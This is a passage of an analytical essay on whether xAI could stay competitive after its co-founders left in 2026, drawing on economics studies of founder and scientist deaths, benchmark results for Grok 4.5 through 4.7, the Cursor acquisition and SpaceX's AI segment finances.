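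OpenAI did well after these exits. GPT-5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index a year after Schulman left, and GPT-5.5 ranked second in June 2026. The Information reported in July that ChatGPT had almost reached 1 billion weekly users, though OpenAI had planned to reach that number seven months earlier.

Unlike xAI, Anthropic has had no publicly known co-founder departures. Its seven co-founders had all left OpenAI in 2020, as Palazzolo (2026) noted in *Anthropic*. The company grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to about 3,000 in May 2026. The research firm Sacra put its annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $9 billion ten months earlier, though the company still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

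Success also gives founders a reason to stay, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that keeping founders helps. A founder who owns part of a company that is growing this fast and has some of the best models in the world has little to gain by leaving.

Thinking Machines Lab lost half of its founders in its first year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the company in February 2025. According to Contrary Research, her five co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, as had 20 of the first 30 or so researchers she recruited. One co-founder left for Meta in the fall of 2025. In January 2026 the company fired another, its technology chief Barret Zoph. It lost five employees within a week, including Zoph, and four of the five joined OpenAI.

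Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, treated the exits from Thinking Machines as part of a fierce competition for AI researchers. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* said the exits had unsettled investors just as the company was trying to raise money at more than four times its last valuation. Both articles appeared too soon after the exits to assess the effect on the company's research.

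### Does OpenAI answer LeCun?

OpenAI is an obvious example to raise against LeCun, but it lost its founders much more slowly than xAI did. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for eight and a half years, almost three times as long as xAI had existed when its last co-founder left. When people leave one at a time, their colleagues can learn their work before the next person goes, but seven of xAI's co-founders left within seven weeks.

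OpenAI also had senior researchers who were not founders. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, now has Sutskever's old job as chief scientist. Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026) shows him speaking for the company on how fast AI should advance. In the fall of 2024, Sherwood News found that OpenAI's overall staff turnover was surprisingly low, despite the upheaval at the top.

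This continuity was limited, as OpenAI also lost some leaders suddenly. Murati, Zoph and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, announced within hours of one another in September 2024 that they were leaving, and The Next Web counted at least 12 senior executives who left in 2025. Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, described the current leaders as those who remained after senior technical and research leaders had left. OpenAI could better withstand these losses because it had roughly 4,500 employees by July 2026, many of whom had worked on leading models, and the most popular chatbot in the world.

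The exits still hurt OpenAI badly, because some of those who left became its competitors. The group that left in 2020 built Anthropic, whose best model outranked OpenAI's in June 2026. Schulman went to Anthropic before he joined Murati. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a new pretraining team, a move he announced on X. OpenAI might be much further ahead if they had all stayed.

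LeCun could fairly reply that xAI lost its founders faster than OpenAI did, that it had fewer experienced people to take over from them, and that its models were falling behind at the time. But the exits are only part of that argument. The number of founders who have left matters less than who remains and whether the company can replace those who left.

### What happens when a founder dies

Comparing companies that lost founders with companies that kept them can't show how the losses affected the companies, because companies that are already struggling probably lose more founders. Economists avoid this problem by studying companies whose founders died. A founder's death usually has nothing to do with how the business is doing, so it comes close to an experiment that removes founders at random.

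The researchers match each company that lost someone with a similar one that didn't, and compare how the two change afterwards. If sales fall by 20% at the companies where a founder died and rise by 10% at the matched companies, the estimated effect is a loss of 30 percentage points. Subtracting the change at the matched companies removes the effect of recessions and anything else that hit both groups.

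Becker and Hvide (2013), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, applied this method to Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007, including 341 whose majority owner had died. After the deaths, sales at those 341 companies fell by about 60% on average and employment by about 17%, and the companies were about 20 percentage points less likely to be in business two years later. They had been doing as well as the comparison companies before the deaths, so business trouble is unlikely to have caused the deaths.

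Their later paper, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), used nearly 1,500 deaths and again found a loss of about 60% of sales at larger start-ups. Small ones were more likely to close. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* explains that, to separate the loss of a founder from the disruption of suddenly losing a boss, the researchers compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those hired from outside. The founders' deaths did much more damage.

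In the 2013 paper, losing a founder who owned exactly half of the company did about half as much damage as losing a majority owner, and losing a minority owner did about a quarter as much. Musk controlled xAI and is still there, so the 60% figure is a better guide to what xAI might lose if he left than to what it lost when the other eleven founders left.

In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2023), Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues studied people whose position was closer to that of xAI's co-founders. They found about 25,000 American start-ups in which one member of the original team had died by the age of 60, and matched each with a start-up of the same age, industry, state and legal form. Owners are hard to identify in payroll data, so for corporations they treated the three best-paid people who had been there from the start as founders. They called everyone else who worked there in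 the first year an "early joiner".

| Who died | Effect on employment | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A founder | −25% | −29% |
| An early joiner | −6% | −6% |

These are averages over the five years after the death, and the companies still had not caught up after ten years. Losing someone hired in the second year had only a temporary effect. Choi and colleagues concluded that the original team creates the habits and unwritten knowledge that make a company work, which economists call organization capital, and that a replacement can't easily bring these in.

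The estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat companies that close. Choi and colleagues measured growth as

$$\frac{Y_t - Y_0}{\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_t + Y_0)}$$

where $Y_0$ is revenue in the year of the death and $Y_t$ is revenue in a later year. A company that closes scores −2, whatever its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues used a function similar to a logarithm that also works for zero, and found that a founder's death cut revenue by 49%. The trouble with that function is that a fall to zero looks larger if revenue is in dollars than if it is in thousands of dollars. Becker and Hvide used the same function in their 2022 paper, so their 60% may be too high.

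### What happens when a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies a setting closer to AI research than sales at a small Norwegian company. It covers 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and 5,267 researchers who had written papers with them. After the deaths, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

The decline was about 12% among the collaborators whose research topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's. Working at the same institution made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues took this to mean that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas, since losing a helpful neighbor or someone with influence over grants would have produced a different pattern.

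A 5 to 8% decline is small compared with the losses at start-ups, but it applies to each of about 47 collaborators per scientist, so the total loss could easily exceed one good researcher's output. In a laboratory, people working on the same problem as a departed founder may become less productive even if none of them leaves.

Newcomers can make up for the loss of leading scientists. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied who published in the fields of 452 star scientists who died. After the deaths, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in those fields, while people who had never worked with the star published almost 9% more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the newcomers fully offset the decline within five years. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to be among the most cited,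 and drew on newer ideas from outside the field.

Musk was hoping for something similar when he said he would rebuild xAI from scratch. New researchers might drop projects that the founders had continued out of habit, or try approaches that nobody had wanted to propose to Ba or Tony Wu. But any biologist can start publishing in a field whose leader has died, whereas xAI has to persuade people to work for Musk. The comparison therefore holds only if xAI can hire them, which LeCun said would be very difficult.

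### Why xAI may be different

All five studies concern small businesses or academic biology, and xAI is neither. Three-quarters of the Norwegian companies had four or fewer employees in their first year, according to Becker and Hvide's summary for VoxEU. A company that small may lose its only salesperson when a founder dies, and it rarely has the money to hire someone equally good, whereas SpaceX can buy a whole company to get its engineers.

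Choi and colleagues also left out start-ups that lost more than one person in their first six years. By their definition, at most three of xAI's eleven co-founders would count as founders, and the other eight as early joiners. There is no good reason to believe the result of simply multiplying the effects on employment, which would leave xAI with $0.75^3 \times 0.94^8 \approx 0.26$ of the staff it would otherwise have had. Eleven exits could do less harm than this because a large company can replace people, or more because nobody is left who remembers how things work.

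Size probably offers some protection. The losses were larger at start-ups where five or fewer of the original team remained, presumably because each person held more of the company's knowledge. xAI had about thirty employees in April 2024 and many more by 2026, so its knowledge was less concentrated. But Choi and colleagues found no sign that the losses were smaller at high-tech companies. Losing a founder also did almost as much damage at companies six to eleven years old as at younger ones, so a company's dependence on its founders seems to fade slowly.

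Azoulay and colleagues warned in both papers that their results might not hold in fields that rely on expensive equipment, as AI now does. Biologists may struggle without a former collaborator's ideas, but an AI researcher's ideas are of little use without thousands of chips to test them on, and xAI still had its computers in Memphis after its founders left.

A resignation also differs from a death in ways that could make the harm smaller or larger. Someone who resigns can hand over work and answer questions later, as Greg Yang offered to do. But they can also join a rival or hire former colleagues. This is one of the biggest risks in AI, as OpenAI learned when former employees founded Anthropic.

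### How exits do harm, and what limits it

The loss of know-how is probably most serious in pretraining. A laboratory must decide which text to train on, in what proportions, how large to make the model and what to do when training becomes unstable. Published methods help with some of this, but researchers rarely publish failed experiments, and a new team may spend months repeating one.

Computing power can partly make up for the loss of experienced researchers. Suppose an experienced researcher's small experiments succeed half the time and a replacement's succeed a quarter of the time. A laboratory with plenty of idle chips can get the same number of useful results by running twice as many experiments. This doesn't work for the final training run of a large model, where good judgment matters most because running it many times and keeping the best result would be too expensive.

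Exits also make recruiting harder, since researchers care who they work with. Murati's first recruits show how many people will follow a leader they trust, and how much that can hurt their old employer. Thinking Machines Lab then lost people in the same way when Zoph left. At xAI, Haotian Liu left at about the same time as his close colleague Guodong Zhang. Such losses can spread, because each departure gives the remaining staff more work and one less reason to stay.

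A rich company can respond to departures by hiring or buying a team that already works well together, which replaces several people at once and brings in unwritten knowledge as well as skills. This limits the harm only if the new team has the particular skills the company lost. The engineers xAI hired from Cursor knew how to build coding tools, but xAI had also lost its heads of pretraining and reasoning.

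Weaker recruiting is probably the most dangerous of these harms for xAI, because most of the remedies depend on hiring. A company can rebuild its know-how in a year or two if it can attract excellent researchers, especially from a rival that is ahead, but if it can't, it will fall further behind even if its former employees never compete with it.

### Founders who leave because the company is behind

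Grok 4 lost first place in August 2025 and was well behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro by the end of November, when eight of the eleven co-founders were still at xAI. The exits of February and March 2026 came too late to have caused that decline. The decline much more likely contributed to the exits, because falling behind gives researchers a reason to look for a better laboratory and their chief executive a reason to replace them.

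A link between replacing a founder and poor performance can be misleading, because investors tend to replace founders at companies that are already in trouble. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) first found that American venture-backed companies that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't. To separate the effect of the replacement from that of the earlier trouble, they used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, contracts that stop people from moving to a competitor. These changes affected how easily a start-up could hire an experienced manager, whether or not it was doing well.

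When Ewens and Marx looked only at the replacements that could be traced to these laws, they found the opposite, that replacing a founder improved performance. This is compatible with the harm that Becker and Hvide found, because they studied founders who died. Investors can choose which founders to replace and find a successor first, whereas death removes good founders as well as bad ones and leaves the company no time to prepare.

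Their result gives some support to Musk's claim that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. The support is weaker than it seems because investors in a start-up usually replace a founder who manages the company, often with a more experienced manager. At xAI, the founder who managed the company stayed, and most of those who left were researchers and engineers. Musk also let them go so quickly that he can hardly have had a successor ready for each.

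The exits and the weak models may also have had a common cause, even if neither caused the other. If Musk set unrealistic deadlines or kept changing xAI's priorities, that could have both delayed its models and driven people away. In that case, persuading the co-founders to stay would have done little good unless Musk also changed how he ran the company.

Even if the exits were only a symptom, they would still be evidence that something was wrong. Most people would think worse of a laboratory's prospects on hearing that all its co-founders had left within two years. But someone who already knows that Grok 4.3 ranked twelfth should give the exits less weight, because the exits and the ranking partly reflect the same problem, and counting both in full would count that problem twice.

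The exits are not enough to support LeCun's forecast if they are only a symptom of xAI being behind, because a company can recover from that. They would keep xAI from catching up only if they did lasting damage themselves, either to the company's knowledge or to its ability to hire. Any such damage should be clearest in models that xAI started to plan after March 2026. If those models are good, xAI was able to overcome the loss of its founders, but if they are poor, the cause could be either the founders' absence or the same management that was there before they left.

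## xAI's record after the judgment, July to December 2026

Less than three weeks after LeCun spoke, xAI released a model that ranked just behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August xAI caught up with OpenAI. By late October it was well behind both companies again. LeCun's forecast looked wrong for part of the summer but much better by the end of the year. However, xAI released these models without any of its eleven co-founders, and the first two ranked far higher than Grok 4.3, which came out just after the last co-founder left.

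### Grok 4.5

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. It scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All three came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so xAI was now third among companies, up from seventh a month earlier. Grok 4.5 scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3 on the same version of the index.

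Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" and said it was roughly comparable with Claude Opus 4.7 (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*). Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 and released Fable 5, so even by Musk's comparison, xAI was behind Anthropic.

The biggest change was in coding, where Musk had admitted in March that xAI could not compete. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which tests a model together with the software that lets it edit files and run commands. Grok 4.5 scored 76 in xAI's own tool, Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code. Grok cost about $2.50 per task, against $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. Its prices were lower, and it used less than a third as many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

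Grok 4.5 did less well on DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model works inside the same neutral software. It scored 53%, against 70% for Fable 5, according to a newsletter review by handyai in *Model Drop*. xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, the document in which a laboratory describes a model's tests and risks.

Grok 4.5 was also more likely to make things up, so xAI lost one of the few clear strengths its models had in the spring. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But it gave wrong answers to 54% of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer, up from 25%. Wrong answers rose from about 16% of all questions to about 26%. Artificial Analysis noted that larger models often have more factual knowledge but are also more overconfident, and Grok 4.5 was three times the size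 of its predecessor.

Grok 4.5 lost fourth place within two days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 59 and 55. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed on July 16 with a score of 57, Artificial Analysis reported. Grok 4.5 was then about seventh.

### Grok 4.6 draws level with OpenAI

xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, only five weeks after Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points and said that xAI was back at the frontier alongside OpenAI, with only Anthropic ahead.

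| Model | Company | Score in August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 61 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 60 |

Artificial Analysis had changed the index since July, and Grok 4.5 scored 56 on the new version. The gain over Grok 4.5 was therefore 5 points, although the two launch scores differ by 7.

Grok 4.6 was also much cheaper than competing models. xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 5, and OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a private test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns to finish its tasks, while Opus 5 took about 103 and did better work. A business that runs thousands of such tasks might reasonably prefer the cheaper model. Sonali Basak, an investment strategist at iCapital,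 told Axios that a company doesn't need the best and most expensive model to succeed.

xAI published its own comparison, which left out Opus 5, the model at the top of the index. Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on only three of the ten tests in it, including one of legal work. It did worst on long tasks in a computer's command line, completing 26% of them, compared with about 34% for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

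John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios he would not say that SpaceX and Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios added that the two leaders were holding back more capable models, including some they considered too sensitive to release. The index can't measure those models, so it may have made xAI look closer to the leaders than it was.

Even so, Grok 4.6 is the best evidence against LeCun's forecast that xAI would not be able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight weeks after he made it, xAI was competing by any ordinary standard, with a model as good as OpenAI's best public one and two points short of Anthropic's. It did not keep that position for long. By September 21, less than six weeks after Grok 4.6 came out, both rivals had newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher,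 2026) compares Grok 4.7 with those two models. Grok 4's lead in the summer of 2025 had also been brief.

### How xAI says it trained Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes changes to every stage of training.

xAI first gave the model a longer "supplemental" training run than Grok 4.5 had received. The extra material included high-quality engineering data, along with text on reasoning and advanced technical concepts that other models had written and xAI had selected. xAI also said it had improved its optimizer, which does the job that Jimmy Ba's Adam was designed for. It didn't say what it had changed, but evidently someone there could still do this work after Ba left.

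The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. xAI had Grok 4.5 produce new examples in science, programming and office work, at several levels of effort. Other models then checked them, and xAI removed the bad ones. Each Grok model can therefore produce much of the fine-tuning data for the next, which helps explain how xAI released a better model after five weeks. But a new model can learn the old one's mistakes if the checks miss them.

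In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Grok 4.6's tasks included web development, computer-aided design and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. xAI said that on long tasks the model had begun to test its own work before moving on.

This is the company's own account, and other laboratories use similar methods, but it is still evidence against the idea that xAI lost the knowledge it needed when its founders left. Supplemental training is easier, though, than pretraining a large new model, which Manuel Kroiss had led. Grok 4.7 had a new base model, so it is a better test of whether xAI could manage without him.

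### The $60 billion purchase of Cursor

xAI had outside help with all three models. In April 2026 SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor, the AI coding startup, that included an option to buy it. In June it said it would do so for $60 billion, about twice what investors had thought Cursor was worth the previous November. It paid entirely in shares, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Cursor announced on August 14 that the deal had closed and that its staff would join the team building Grok, in a post quoted by tbreak.

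xAI needed the help. Bloomberg reported in April that even xAI's own staff often used Claude for coding, as Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, recalled. A company whose engineers prefer a rival's product is unlikely to persuade other engineers to switch.

Musk spoke to all of Cursor's staff for the first time around August 15, days after Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model. Pearl relayed an account of the talk by The Information, which had five anonymous sources. Musk reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX were dominant in their markets but that xAI had "fallen behind", that he wasn't used to losing and that Grok desperately needed to catch up. He also praised Anthropic.

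Musk had been much more cheerful in public. Yicai counted about ten posts praising Grok 4.6 that he shared within two hours of its release, and he ranked it first on intelligence, speed and cost combined. The private remarks are secondhand, and Musk may have exaggerated the problem to motivate his new employees. But the remarks fit what he said publicly in March, and he had little reason to tell new employees that xAI was losing if he thought it had already caught up.

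His remarks support LeCun's view of xAI's position at the time, but not the conclusion that it wouldn't improve. Musk bought Cursor because he thought it could improve xAI's position.

### How much of the improvement came from Cursor?

Cursor contributed data as well as people. It can observe how software engineers use its coding tool, and Yicai reported that Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of this data, showing how developers changed their code, used tools and worked with AI agents. Public code on the internet mostly shows the finished program, but a model that has to repair software needs to learn the steps engineers take to get there, including what they do when the first attempt fails.

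Cursor's engineers also helped train the models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, more than a month before the purchase closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* presented that model as a joint release. The timing of Grok's improvements suggests that Cursor mattered a lot, and so does the fact that they were largest in coding and long office tasks.

But xAI made other large changes at the same time. Musk said Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. The jump from 35% to 52% on factual questions probably came from the extra size, because a model learns little about history or medicine from recordings of programmers at work. Grok 4.6 then had more training and a better optimizer. Yicai warned against crediting the purchase alone, since computing power, data, later training and engineering all affect a model's quality.

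Comparing two copies of Grok 4.5, one trained with Cursor's data and one without, would isolate Cursor's contribution, but training both would be expensive and xAI had no commercial reason to do it. Cursor most likely explains much of the improvement in coding and less of the improvement in other areas.

Some of Grok 4.5's apparent gain came from a mistake in its training data. According to handyai, xAI accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding ability. Cursor withdrew those scores. The Intelligence Index doesn't use CursorBench, so it isn't affected. The mistake is a reason to be careful with later CursorBench results, particularly because SpaceX now owns Cursor.

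Musk's ability to buy the whole Cursor team matters more to LeCun's argument than which part of Cursor helped. The purchase cost $60 billion, but it gave xAI the skill it lacked most without Musk having to recruit people one at a time.

### Grok 4.7

Musk said in August that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". It arrived on September 21, nearly six weeks later.

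xAI and Cursor had trained it together on a new and larger base model, the version of a language model that comes out of pretraining. According to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7*, the reinforcement learning also took longer than before and concentrated on problems that take many hours. The price stayed the same. These are the results that Cursor published, with the best score in each row in bold:

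| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 46.3% | 41.7% | **51.8%** |
| DeepSWE (software) | 71.0% | **72.7%** | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | **64.0%** | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects, Elo) | 1,657 | 1,487 | **1,678** |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 37.6% | 37.3% | **57.9%** |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | **19.6%** | 2.5% | 6.7% |
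| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 56.7% | 60.5% | **62.1%** |

Grok 4.7 was clearly better than Grok 4.6, which had completed only 20.3% of the command-line tasks. But it did not surpass every model that existed in August, because GPT-5.6 Sol still beat it on two of the seven tests. Fable 5.1 beat it on four. The table omits GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, which Deutscher noted also beat Grok 4.7 in electrical engineering.

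Grok 4.7 beat GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the test of tasks from real jobs, by 1,695 points to 1,542. Under the Elo formula, that gap implies Grok would do the better job about 71% of the time. The result is surprising given that GPT-6 Astra placed second on the Intelligence Index in October, and it suggests that GDPval was unusually favorable to Grok.

The new base model is good evidence that xAI could still do pretraining. Grok 4.7 came out six months after Kroiss left, so other people probably did most of the work, even if he had helped plan it. They made a bigger and better model, but could not improve as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both released stronger models by then.

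### After the index changed

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on October 27, and 60% of the score now comes from tests that keep their questions or answers private. A laboratory can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look better than it is.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. Artificial Analysis did not mention Grok in the announcement.

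It does set an upper limit on Grok's score. If Artificial Analysis had tested Grok 4.7 by then, the model scored no higher than Gemini 4 Argon's 50 points, which was at least 8 points behind the leader. xAI also led none of the index's nine tests, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each led at least one.

Grok 4.6 scored 31 on a slightly revised version of the new index, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives the median for comparable models as 44. The score can't be compared with the 61 it got in August, but the model had tied for third place then and was now well below the median for its class. This was partly because of newer rivals and partly because Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval, where Grok had done particularly well, and gave more weight to science and difficult coding.

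Grok 4.7 presumably scores well above 31, given how much it improved on Grok 4.6. But it still trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Grok 4.7 had completed 37.6% of the tasks, by Cursor's figures, while Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 67% when Artificial Analysis ran the test for the new index. Different software around the models may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

At the start of December, Grok 4.7 was still xAI's newest model, and Grok 5 had apparently not been released. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had released further versions of Gemini 4. xAI was probably fourth at best, and it may have been lower, since Meta and Moonshot had matched or passed it on some tests.

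This record doesn't clearly support either LeCun or his critics. xAI rose from seventh place among companies to third in one month, and matched OpenAI's best public model in two. Companies that can't attract or keep good researchers don't usually improve that quickly. But LeCun predicted that xAI would not keep up, and after releasing three models in eleven weeks over the summer, it was again some distance behind.

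### Who joined and who left

LeCun's claim that Musk would find it "very, very difficult" to hire top researchers is harder to check than his forecast, because it depends on who turned Musk down. The largest group to join was Cursor's staff, who came with the purchase and didn't have to choose xAI over its competitors.

They could choose to leave, however. Pearl, again citing The Information, wrote that 45 people had left Cursor since the partnership began in April. The startup was also hiring quickly during that time, and its total staff had recently grown. Some of the 45 may not have wanted to work for Musk, but a takeover at twice the previous valuation also makes some employees rich enough to quit. Because their reasons are unknown, the departures are only weak evidence for LeCun's judgment, and the new hires are evidence against it.

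It is also unclear who took over from the co-founders who had run research. The announcements of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 describe the training in some detail but don't name the people who led it. The models are better evidence of the successors' ability than their names would be. Whoever replaced Kroiss, Ba and Tony Wu was good enough to match OpenAI for a few weeks, but perhaps not good enough to keep up.

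Musk's rivals were also losing people. Axios reported in August that many of Google's top AI researchers had left, including its chief scientist, and that its Gemini models had suffered setbacks. Google doesn't have Musk's reputation as a harsh employer, so laboratories can evidently lose their best people for other reasons. Two months later, Gemini 4 Argon was the best model from any company other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had many more researchers than xAI to begin with, but its recovery is another reason not to conclude too much from departures.

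In November, xAI laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. That was most of the team, according to people familiar with the situation quoted in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Musk had made Imagine one of xAI's four core areas in February, and Guodong Zhang, who led it, left in March.

The layoffs show that xAI had largely given up on developing video generation, which it had recently considered essential. They aren't evidence that people refused to work for Musk, because the layoffs were his decision. Concentrating on coding and office work may be sensible, because businesses pay more for those than most people pay to make videos. If xAI now fills the gap in Grok with another company's video model, it would be conceding that it can't compete in video, but the layoffs alone don't establish that it will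 do this.

They may also make hiring harder, because a researcher considering a job at xAI will have noticed that a core team could be reduced to almost nothing in nine months.

### What the AI segment earned

SpaceX's AI segment did far better than its models. These are its results for the first three quarters of 2026:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
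| Operating result | Loss of $2.47 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | Probably a profit |

Second-quarter revenue was 247% higher than a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that new cloud-computing contracts had given the segment its first positive adjusted EBITDA. This measure excludes depreciation, among other costs, and therefore most of what SpaceX pays for chips. The segment still lost money when depreciation was included.

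One customer, which SpaceX called only "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of the company's $7.8 billion revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* suggests, based on the figure, that the customer was Anthropic. If it was, one of Grok's main competitors provided about 59% of the AI segment's revenue. Everything else in the segment, including X, Grok and the other renters, brought in only about $1 billion.

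Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the AI segment's revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter and passed that of Starlink's division. SpaceX had an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion of this, which leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. The rocket division had lost roughly $0.6 billion in the previous quarter. If it lost money again, the AI segment made more than $0.4 billion, its first operating profit since SpaceX bought xAI.

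SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater use of Grok. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) broke the revenue down into $538 million from advertising and just over $7 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines rent with subscriptions and so doesn't show what Grok earned. But Anthropic's full rent, which started in July, comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the segment's revenue.

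Without that rent, the segment's revenue would have been about $3.8 billion, still nearly five times its revenue in the first quarter. Some of this came from Google, which was paying a reduced fee until October, and some from Cursor, which belonged to SpaceX for about half of the quarter. Grok may have grown quickly too, but SpaceX has not published figures that would show whether it did. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, about four and a half times the AI segment's revenue without the rent.

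LeCun saw xAI as little more than a business that rents out data centers. That was an exaggeration in June and remained one after xAI had produced three competitive models, but it had become a more accurate description of where the company's money came from. ICTbusiness listed Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI as computing customers, and all three develop their own AI models. SpaceX also signed further agreements, and its management expected cloud services to contribute most to near-term growth, according to S&P Global (2026).

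SpaceX was spending heavily to supply these customers. The AI segment's capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. In the first quarter it had been nine times revenue, so renting out computers had made the expansion much easier to afford. But *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, expected the whole company's capital spending to roughly double in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion. Management wanted up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, though S&P Global considered about 15 more realistic.

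Anthropic and Google can both end their contracts early, so they could leave before SpaceX has recovered the cost. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for it. SpaceX has not said how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. If the industry crashed, as LeCun also warned it could, xAI could lose its rental income at the same time as its rivals lost their customers.
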